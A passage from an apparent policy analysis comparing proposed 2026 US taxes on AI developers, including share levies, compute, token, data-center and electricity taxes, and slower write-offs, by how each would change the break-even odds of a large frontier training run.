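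A tax would differ because it would apply to every American developer and no company could remove it alone. But lobbyists could use the same arguments against it, pointing to foreign rivals and the huge sums the companies need. In a Lawfare discussion, the legal scholar Gad Weiss described the public-interest version of the argument, that society could benefit if OpenAI attracted capital on better terms and built AGI that it could not have built otherwise.

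Weiss (2026) also finds that profit caps are easy to get around, especially when investors have strategic motives or can gain indirectly. For example, Microsoft could accept a cap on its OpenAI shares and still profit from selling computing power to OpenAI.

### Making the promise harder to break

A contract can bind a developer more firmly than a public pledge, but breaking it may cost less than honoring it. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, compares the cost of paying with the cost of defaulting. If a developer owes $100 billion and expects a 30% chance that a court will make it pay in full, defaulting costs $31 billion on average, including $1 billion in legal fees.

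Judges might also dismiss the lost donations as too speculative if the developer broke the contract before it earned a windfall. At that stage, the developer could sell its technology to a buyer that had never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit under the Clause, so selling would not reduce the donation. That is true if the price is as large as the windfall would have been. But under the brackets above, a developer that sold early for $800 billion would donate only $6.8 billion, and the buyer would owe nothing on later profits.

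Shares are a stronger device than a promise of money, because English courts treat some company shares as unique and are more willing to make a company hand them over than to make it pay a promised sum. A developer could issue shares to a charitable trust now, or give the trust a right to shares once the company's market value passed a set level. OpenAI's non-profit already holds such a right. Investors can read the terms of a right like this in the company's documents and allow for it in the price they pay, without guessing what Congress will do.

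A government could try to make a tax harder to repeal by giving voters a stake in it. Sanders's proposal includes dividend payments and money for housing, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). People who receive a payment every year will probably defend the tax that funds it. A tax on profit can't build that support during the loss-making years.

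### Profit shifting and a global tax

Even if the tax remains law, investors may also doubt that a developer will pay it, because the developer could use profit shifting, which means reporting profits in a low-tax country without necessarily moving the work there. For example, a foreign subsidiary could own the developer's models and receive the customers' payments.

Suppose a developer earns $100 billion and reports half of it abroad at a 12% rate. Under a 21% US tax, it pays $16.5 billion in total. Raising the US rate to 31% increases the total to $21.5 billion. That is $5 billion more, half of what the increase would raise if all the profit were reported in the US. The higher rate also increases the tax saved by shifting another dollar abroad from 9 cents to 19 cents. Investors who expect this profit shifting will take the announced tax less seriously.

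A developer has reason to move its models abroad early, because US law generally taxes the value of what a company transfers out of the country, and that value is lower before profits are in sight. It is probably late for Anthropic to do this cheaply. Moving the headquarters is harder, since the United States generally treats a company that reincorporates abroad as American if its former shareholders own at least 80% of it. New developers could start in another country.

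The Windfall Clause avoids much of the profit-shifting problem because it counts the whole group's profits worldwide. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* seeks a similar result through international tax rules. The non-profit wants the largest and most profitable companies to pay higher rates, so a developer earning $100 billion might pay more than 30% instead of an ordinary rate of about 20%. The paper cites estimates that companies shift around 40% of global corporate profits offshore.

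Its plan builds on two sets of rules that more than 140 countries negotiated through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries:

- One gives the countries where customers live the right to tax a quarter of a large company's profit above a 10% margin. If a developer made $60 billion on $200 billion of revenue, $10 billion would be taxable in those countries. Windfall Trust suggests raising the share to as much as half.
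- The other sets a minimum tax of 15% for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Windfall Trust suggests perhaps 25%, and makes a rough estimate that this would raise at least $400 billion more a year worldwide.

The global minimum tax shows one way to make a future windfall tax credible. If a company's home country taxes it below the minimum, other countries where it operates can collect the difference. A home government that cut its tax below the minimum would lose revenue without saving the company much money, so the company would gain little by lobbying for the cut.

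However, this protection doesn't cover the main American developers. The United States withdrew its support for the global minimum tax in January 2025, and a deal a year later exempted American multinationals from it. The rules on taxing profits in customers' countries have also stalled, mainly over US objections. Windfall Trust calls its plan a long-term strategy and says a recession or crisis caused by AI might make governments more willing to adopt it. Until then, investors have little reason to account for a global windfall tax when they price a developer's shares.

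## Compare taxes that fall due before profit

Congress can tax something that a loss-making developer already has instead of relying on a distant promise. Most of the AI tax proposals of 2026 would do this by taking part of the developer's shares, or by charging for the computing power it uses, the AI services it sells or the data centers it rents.

One way to compare these taxes is by how much each changes the chance of success a developer needs to start the $10 billion training run. Under today's 21% profit tax, a developer with no other income needs at least a 24.8% chance. A tax that barely changes this minimum is unlikely to slow the race, however much money it raises.

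### Taxes paid in shares

U.S. Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill of June 2026, would give the government half of every large AI company by requiring each company to issue new shares to it. As the American Action Forum points out in *An End to AI Competition*, a company with 100 shares would create 100 more. Private owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company.

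Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company would owe the tax once its annual AI sales passed $200 million, even if it made no profit. OpenAI took in that much about every two days in the third quarter of 2026. The tax would be due in shares 90 days after the bill became law or after a company first qualified, according to the bill's summary. Half of OpenAI is worth $625 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, whereas a profit tax will probably collect little from it before the 2030s.

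The developer pays in shares, not cash, so the tax doesn't reduce the money it planned to spend. Nobody has to value the company either, because half of the shares is half of the company at any price. This avoids a difficulty that Faivre and Cen see in many taxes.

#### Before and after the levy

Suppose the government already owns half of a developer that has $10 billion in the bank. If the developer spends the money on the training run, its private owners in effect pay $5 billion. If the run succeeds, their half of the after-tax prize is worth $20.16 billion today. Their break-even probability is still 5 ÷ 20.16, or 24.8%, so the levy has made them poorer without changing which runs are worth starting.

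Investors who expect the levy but haven't yet put their money in must pay the full $10 billion, and if the model works, sales soon pass $200 million and the government takes half of the company. That leaves them a prize worth only $20.16 billion, so they need a 49.6% chance of success to break even. Even the possibility of the bill has some effect. If investors give it a 10% chance of becoming law, they expect to keep 95% of the prize on average, and their break-even probability is 26.1%.

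Sanders describes the tax as one-time, but it would apply again whenever a company issued shares, including shares for staff. Suppose Anthropic had already paid it before raising $65 billion in May 2026, when the company was worth $900 billion. For every share it sold to investors, it would have had to give another to the government. The company would then have been worth $965 billion, with the government owning $482.5 billion, the new investors $65 billion and the earlier private owners $417.5 billion. Those owners held $450 billion before the sale, so raising the money would have cost them $32.5 billion. They would therefore want a 49.6% chance of success before selling shares to pay for a run, but still 24.8% if the company paid with cash or debt.

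The bill would be hardest on developers that still need to sell shares. Anthropic has plenty of cash after its November offering, but Rolfes expects OpenAI to use nearly $110 billion in 2028. OpenAI would have to borrow more, accept the extra dilution or spend less.

The sales threshold creates two problems. If a company worth $5 billion has annual sales just under $200 million, a small increase in sales could cost its owners $2.5 billion. A lab that trained very large models and used them only for its own research might never owe the tax.

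#### Using the votes to slow development

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes him as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". The levy would hardly change the training decisions of a developer with plenty of cash, so any slowdown at such a developer would have to come from the government's votes.

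A seven-person commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The directors could put public safety ahead of profit even when this hurt the other shareholders. Half of the votes is enough to block a proposal but not to pass one. The government would also receive its portion of every class of stock, presumably including the special share that gives Anthropic's founders their majority.

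However, the bill bars the commission from voting in ways that coordinate competing companies. Government directors could press OpenAI to delay a model for testing, but they couldn't arrange for Anthropic to delay its own in return. In Gan's model of the race, a developer that slows down alone reduces the danger much less than a common limit would. American Action Forum expects the commission's goals to produce similar votes at every company despite the ban. It counts these similar votes as a harm to competition, though someone worried about racing might consider them the bill's most useful effect.

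Public ownership would also give voters a financial interest in faster AI development. The bill allows Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year. At the $7 trillion Sanders's office estimates, that would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person. A slowdown that cut share prices by 30% would reduce this to about $700. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports a related objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who argues that a government can't regulate companies neutrally when it partly owns them.

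The bill might also slow Google by cutting its AI research off from the advertising profits that pay for it and let Google deduct its cost immediately. Companies would have to separate their AI business from their other businesses, and the two could not share financing or staff, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). Unless the separate AI company had enough profit of its own, from cloud computing for example, its break-even probability would rise from 20.1% toward 24.8%. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) questions whether a large, integrated technology company could make this separation.

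#### Turning shares into money

The government would own the shares early but might wait a long time for cash. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies don't typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money and could eventually run out. It could force the companies to pay dividends. It could also collect more shares every year, but Avi-Yonah thinks this could completely dilute the private owners.

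At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the government's half of Anthropic would be worth $750 billion, and a 5% annual payment would be $37.5 billion. For the government to receive that much in dividends, Anthropic would have to pay $75 billion in total dividends, more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. Sanders's bill would not require the fund to sell shares to cover the payments, so Congress might have to borrow the money or find it elsewhere in the budget.

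Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose academic article inspired the bill, are more optimistic. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they say the fund could regularly sell some of its shares without losing its influence, and the government could borrow against the rest. They also argue that a tax need not be paid in cash, citing a 1929 Supreme Court case that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Their larger aim is to give the public a say in how the companies behave. Avi-Yonah agrees that this is the main advantage, but would prefer a "golden share", a special share that gives the government control over important decisions.

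The economist Dean Baker has suggested replacing the profit tax, currently 21%, with a government stake of the same percentage. According to Avi-Yonah, Baker reasons that the government is already a partner in the company's profits and losses. This resembles Domar and Musgrave's reasoning.

As a shareholder, the government would bear its part of a loss even if the developer never made a profit. Private owners would in effect pay $7.9 billion of the $10 billion cost and keep $79 billion of the prize, the same as under a profit tax with an immediate refund. The break-even probability would therefore fall from 24.8% to 20.1%. Baker's swap could encourage OpenAI to train more because it would remove a tax that gives poor relief for losses.

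In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund that would collect shares more gradually, with companies above a certain valuation paying 2.5% of their market value in shares every year. An investor who paid for the training run at the start would keep about 88% of the original stake after five payments and would need a 28.1% chance of success. Because the tax recurs, it would keep affecting new investment, unlike a one-off levy.

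Faivre and Cen note that OpenAI revived the fund in a recent policy paper. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that Altman and President Trump have since favored a voluntary arrangement, which they expect would give the public shares without votes. If each company could choose whether and when to contribute, investors would have little reason to pay less for its shares now.

### A charge on computing power

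A compute tax falls due when a developer buys or uses computing power. At a 10% rate, the $10 billion run costs $11 billion. If the developer can deduct the tax from later profits, it owes 21% of $89 billion on success and keeps $81.31 billion, which is worth $40.43 billion today. Its break-even probability is 11 ÷ 40.43, or 27.2%.

Raising the profit tax from 21% to about 29% would have the same effect on this decision. The increase would collect $7.2 billion in year five, but only if the run succeeded, while the compute tax would collect $1 billion immediately, whatever the outcome. A 10% charge on the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure for future models in the first half of 2026 would have raised $970 million while the company was making an operating loss.

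A 10% compute tax also affects Google, raising its break-even probability from 20.1% to 22.1%, whereas a higher profit tax leaves it unchanged. In the contest between developers, the compute tax makes all of them buy about 9% less computing power, whatever their other income, and doesn't change their chances of winning. Raising the profit tax to 29% in the two-developer contest cuts spending by 3% if the winner can deduct its costs immediately, or 7% if it has to wait five years.

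Even so, the charge would rarely stop a confident developer. One with a 60% chance of success would still expect to gain $13.3 billion from the run, compared with $14.2 billion without the charge. The charge would be more likely to shrink the run than to prevent it. In the earlier example of adding $2 billion to a $10 billion run, the extra computing had to raise the chance of success by 4.7 percentage points to be worth buying. With the charge, it would have to raise the chance by 5.2 points.

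#### Objections to taxing computing

Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Cato Institute), objects that a compute tax falls on something companies use to make other products. If the tax raises the price of an AI service that a drug company uses for research, the company may pass the cost on to patients. Products that take more steps to make can therefore end up with more tax hidden in their prices. Economists usually prefer to tax the final product or the profit.

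This is a good objection to a compute tax meant to raise money. Michel adds that such a tax would not cover the federal deficit even if it took all of the $1.4 trillion that one optimistic forecast expects companies to spend on AI next year. The objection is weaker if the aim is to discourage training. Congress could also limit the tax to very large training runs and leave the drug company alone, but developers would then have reason to split up their runs or describe them as something else.

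For anyone who wants a slower race, the more serious risk is that developers will move work abroad. ITIF says that AI companies are already looking at data center sites in Brazil and Mexico, and that the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a hub. A developer would move a training run if moving cost less than the tax, so a 10% rate could work where a 50% rate would mostly push training abroad. Congress could tax the computing that American companies use abroad, but not their foreign rivals. Against an equal foreign rival, a 10% tax would reduce an American developer's chance of winning from 50% to 48%.

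Under a compute tax, developers would also look for ways to train the same model with less computing power. Gordon and Patel warn that such a tax collects less as training becomes more efficient. Developers could use fewer chips per model without delaying the models. Scarce chips also weaken the tax, because sellers might have to absorb part of it while developers kept using every available chip.

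Supporters of a tax on computing want to give workers and policymakers time to adjust. The tax also falls due before anyone knows whether a model will be profitable or dangerous. But it charges the same for computing used to test a model's safety as for computing used to make the model more capable.

Existing contracts limit how soon the tax could work. The tax could cost Anthropic as much as $7 billion on the $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due between October 2026 and September 2027. Where Anthropic can't cancel, it would pay the tax and use the computing power anyway, so the tax would affect future contracts more than current ones.

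### Taxes on tokens and AI sales

Representative Greg Casar's bill of August 2026 would tax large AI companies on the value of their tokens or their AI revenue, whichever was higher, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Casar told The New York Times, in an interview carried by TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that using both measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

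PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, lists the bill's starting rates as 2% on tokens and 3% on transactions. The rates would rise if more than 5% of workers were unemployed, counting people who had given up looking for a job. The tax would start a year after the bill became law. At 3%, Anthropic would have owed about $510 million on its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, nearly doubling its operating loss for the quarter.

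The tax would still have a small effect on the training decision, because a failed run sells no tokens. Suppose a successful run needs $125 billion of sales to produce the $100 billion prize and spends the other $25 billion serving customers. A 3% sales tax takes $3.75 billion, which raises the break-even probability to 25.7%.

A token tax could also change how developers use their computing. If it applies only to tokens they sell, a developer owes nothing on the tokens its models produce while helping to design the next model. Anthropic hopes to speed up its research by using its models this way. This exemption would hardly matter at a low tax rate, but at a high rate developers might serve fewer customers and keep more computing for research. The tax could then slow the spread of AI while speeding up the race.

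Many economists argue that Congress should raise the profit tax instead, because it lets companies use AI in the most profitable way before they pay. Casar replied that AI use would grow as unemployment grew, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. In his office's press release, the computer scientist Serena Booth adds that Casar's tax would raise little if AI replaced few jobs. But the unemployment rate is an odd trigger for someone worried about racing, because a dangerous model could arrive before many people had lost their jobs.

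### Taxes on data centers

Loss-making developers mostly rent their computing, so a tax on data centers reaches them through higher rent. In August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden's staff proposed a tax on the gross receipts of companies that operate data centers. Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) suggests a low single-digit rate but gives no exact figure. If operators passed on all of a 3% tax, the $10 billion run would cost $10.3 billion and the break-even probability would be 25.5%.

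Google makes no sale when it trains its own models in its own data centers, so it could avoid a tax based only on actual sales. The staff would therefore estimate minimum receipts by adding a normal profit to a data center's costs. If a data center costs Google $3 billion a year, including part of the price of its buildings and chips, a 10% markup would bring its estimated receipts to $3.3 billion. At a 3% rate, Google would owe $99 million.

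The minimum would cover operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets. It would also cover any data center that sells more than half of its services to one customer, if that customer spends at least $2 billion a year on them. OpenAI easily meets that spending threshold, having paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025. The thresholds are only examples, and the staff had not yet decided how to treat foreign data centers that serve Americans.

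Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, objects that a tax on revenue is owed whether or not a company can pay it. For a model data center with $220 million of revenue and $33 million of profit before tax, a 3% revenue tax takes $6.6 million, or 20% of the profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80% of the profit, the owner would have nothing left.

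Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson make the same point in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank. A 4% tax on receipts takes 40% of a company's profit if its margin is 10%, and 200% if its margin is 2%. A company making a loss has to pay the tax from its savings or its investors' money.

A tax can only collect money during the loss-making years if loss-making companies have to pay it, so anyone who wants to slow the race at that stage has to accept this. The tax would still be unfair, because it would be hardest on operators with thin margins, while Microsoft or Google could afford it easily. If smaller operators closed, developers would depend more on their own competitors.

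#### Electricity and equipment

In May 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an excise tax on the electricity that data centers use, with bigger data centers paying more, but *Warren for TIME* (Warren, 2026) gives no rate. Representative Andrea Salinas has since proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

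Electricity is a small part of the cost of training. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and uses 1.5 kilowatts including its cooling, a $10 billion run uses 7.5 billion kilowatt-hours. Salinas's tax would add $75 million, or 0.75%, and raise the break-even probability to about 25.0%. To match a 10% compute tax, the electricity tax would have to be about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Virginia already has an electricity tax of this kind. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) reports a rate of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028. The state can collect no more than $600 million a year, a cap reached at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. Beyond that point, data centers as a group would pay no additional tax for using more electricity.

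Virginia also kept its sales tax exemption for data center equipment. Ramzanali lists such exemptions among the tax breaks that help pay for the AI boom. If chips make up half the cost of renting computing, ending an exemption from a 6% sales tax would add about 3% to the rent. That would affect a training run as much as Wyden's levy at 3% and about four times as much as Salinas's tax. But a state acting alone might lose its data centers to a neighbor.

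### Slower write-offs

Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill from July 2026, would stop companies from deducting the whole cost of AI data center equipment in the first year. It would apply to a data center if at least 20% of it were for developing or running AI. Data centers with a gold or platinum rating from LEED, a green building certification, would keep the full first-year deduction.

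Suppose Google buys $10 billion of chips. Today it can save $2.1 billion in tax in the first year. Under the ordinary depreciation schedule for computers, it would save $420 million that year and the other $1.68 billion over the next five. At a 15% discount rate, the delay would cost it about $430 million and raise its break-even probability from 20.1% to 21.2%.

If a developer with no taxable income bought the same chips, the change would not affect its training decision. It can't use the deduction until year five, and by then it could have deducted the full $10 billion even under the slower schedule, so its break-even probability stays at 24.8%.

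A developer that rents its chips loses no deduction either, since it deducts the rent as it uses them. The owner might raise the rent to recover the cost of the delay. At a 15% discount rate, the owner would need extra rent worth about 5.5% of the chips' price. If the chips make up half of the cost of renting, the developer's break-even probability would rise to about 25.5%. Many owners would accept a return below 15%, which would make the rent increase smaller.

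Warner's bill would therefore slow Google's own training more than OpenAI's, whereas a higher profit tax would do the opposite. The bill would also raise little money in the long run, because companies would pay earlier and then claim their delayed deductions. Lautz and colleagues estimate that it would bring in $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, mostly in the first four years, and that the government would be losing money on it by 2034. They argue that this change in timing would still discourage some investment in the United States and encourage some abroad.

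The bill's disclosure rules might matter more to someone trying to limit the race. Operators of data centers that need at least 25 megawatts would have to report their electricity use and peak demand every year, and submit estimates 180 days before a new data center opened. Regulators could use these figures to estimate how much computing capacity was coming online, which would help them enforce a compute tax.

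Making developers write off research more slowly would tax them sooner than Warner's change would. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for future models and had an operating loss of $693 million. If all that spending had counted as domestic research, and the 10% limit on first-year deductions from 2022 to 2024 had still applied, the loss would have become about $8 billion of taxable income. Anthropic could then have owed up to $1.7 billion in tax before using past losses and credits. Warner's bill does not change the research write-off.

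### Which proposals aim to slow AI

Few of these proposals aim at the race between frontier developers. Sanders wants the public to have the power to slow AI, but the bill leaves that decision to the commission. Supporters of a compute tax, such as Simon Johnson, mostly want to slow automation. In an article for The American Prospect, Casar writes that the tax has two purposes, to slow job losses and to pay for new jobs (Rep. Greg Casar's office).

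Wyden's staff want revenue and say their plan won't end data center development. Warren wants to raise money for public programs while keeping the United States competitive in the AI race. Altman's fund would spread the gains. Warner's bill would end a tax break and make public how much electricity and water data centers use.

The table assumes a developer with no other income, which needs a 24.8% chance of success under today's rules:

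| Proposal | When it falls due | What it is measured by | Break-even probability | Main aim | Main weakness as a way to slow the race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders's share tax | 90 days after the law passes or the company qualifies, and again when it issues shares | 50% of the company's shares | 24.8% for cash the company already holds; 49.6% for new investors' money | Public ownership, revenue and power to slow AI | The commission can't coordinate rivals |
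| Altman's American Equity Fund (2021 version) | Every year | 2.5% of market value, in shares | 28.1% | Sharing the gains | Altman now favors a voluntary arrangement |
| Baker's government stake | In place of the profit tax | 21% of the company's shares | 20.1% | Replacing the profit tax | Makes training more attractive |
| Compute tax at 10% | When the developer buys or uses computing | Cost of computing | 27.2% | Mostly slowing automation | Training can move abroad or become more efficient |
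| Casar's token tax at 3% | On sales, starting a year after the law passes | Token value or AI revenue | 25.7% | Slowing job losses and funding jobs | May miss AI that developers use for their own research |
| Wyden's data center levy at 3% | As operators earn revenue | Actual or estimated receipts | 25.5% | Revenue | The rate is low |
| Salinas's electricity tax | As data centers use power | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | 25.0% | Revenue | Electricity is a small part of the cost |
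| Warner's slower write-offs | When a profitable owner files its tax return | Cost of data center equipment | 24.8% for a developer that owns its chips; up to about 25.5% for one that rents | Ending a tax break, and disclosure | Barely affects developers with no taxable income |
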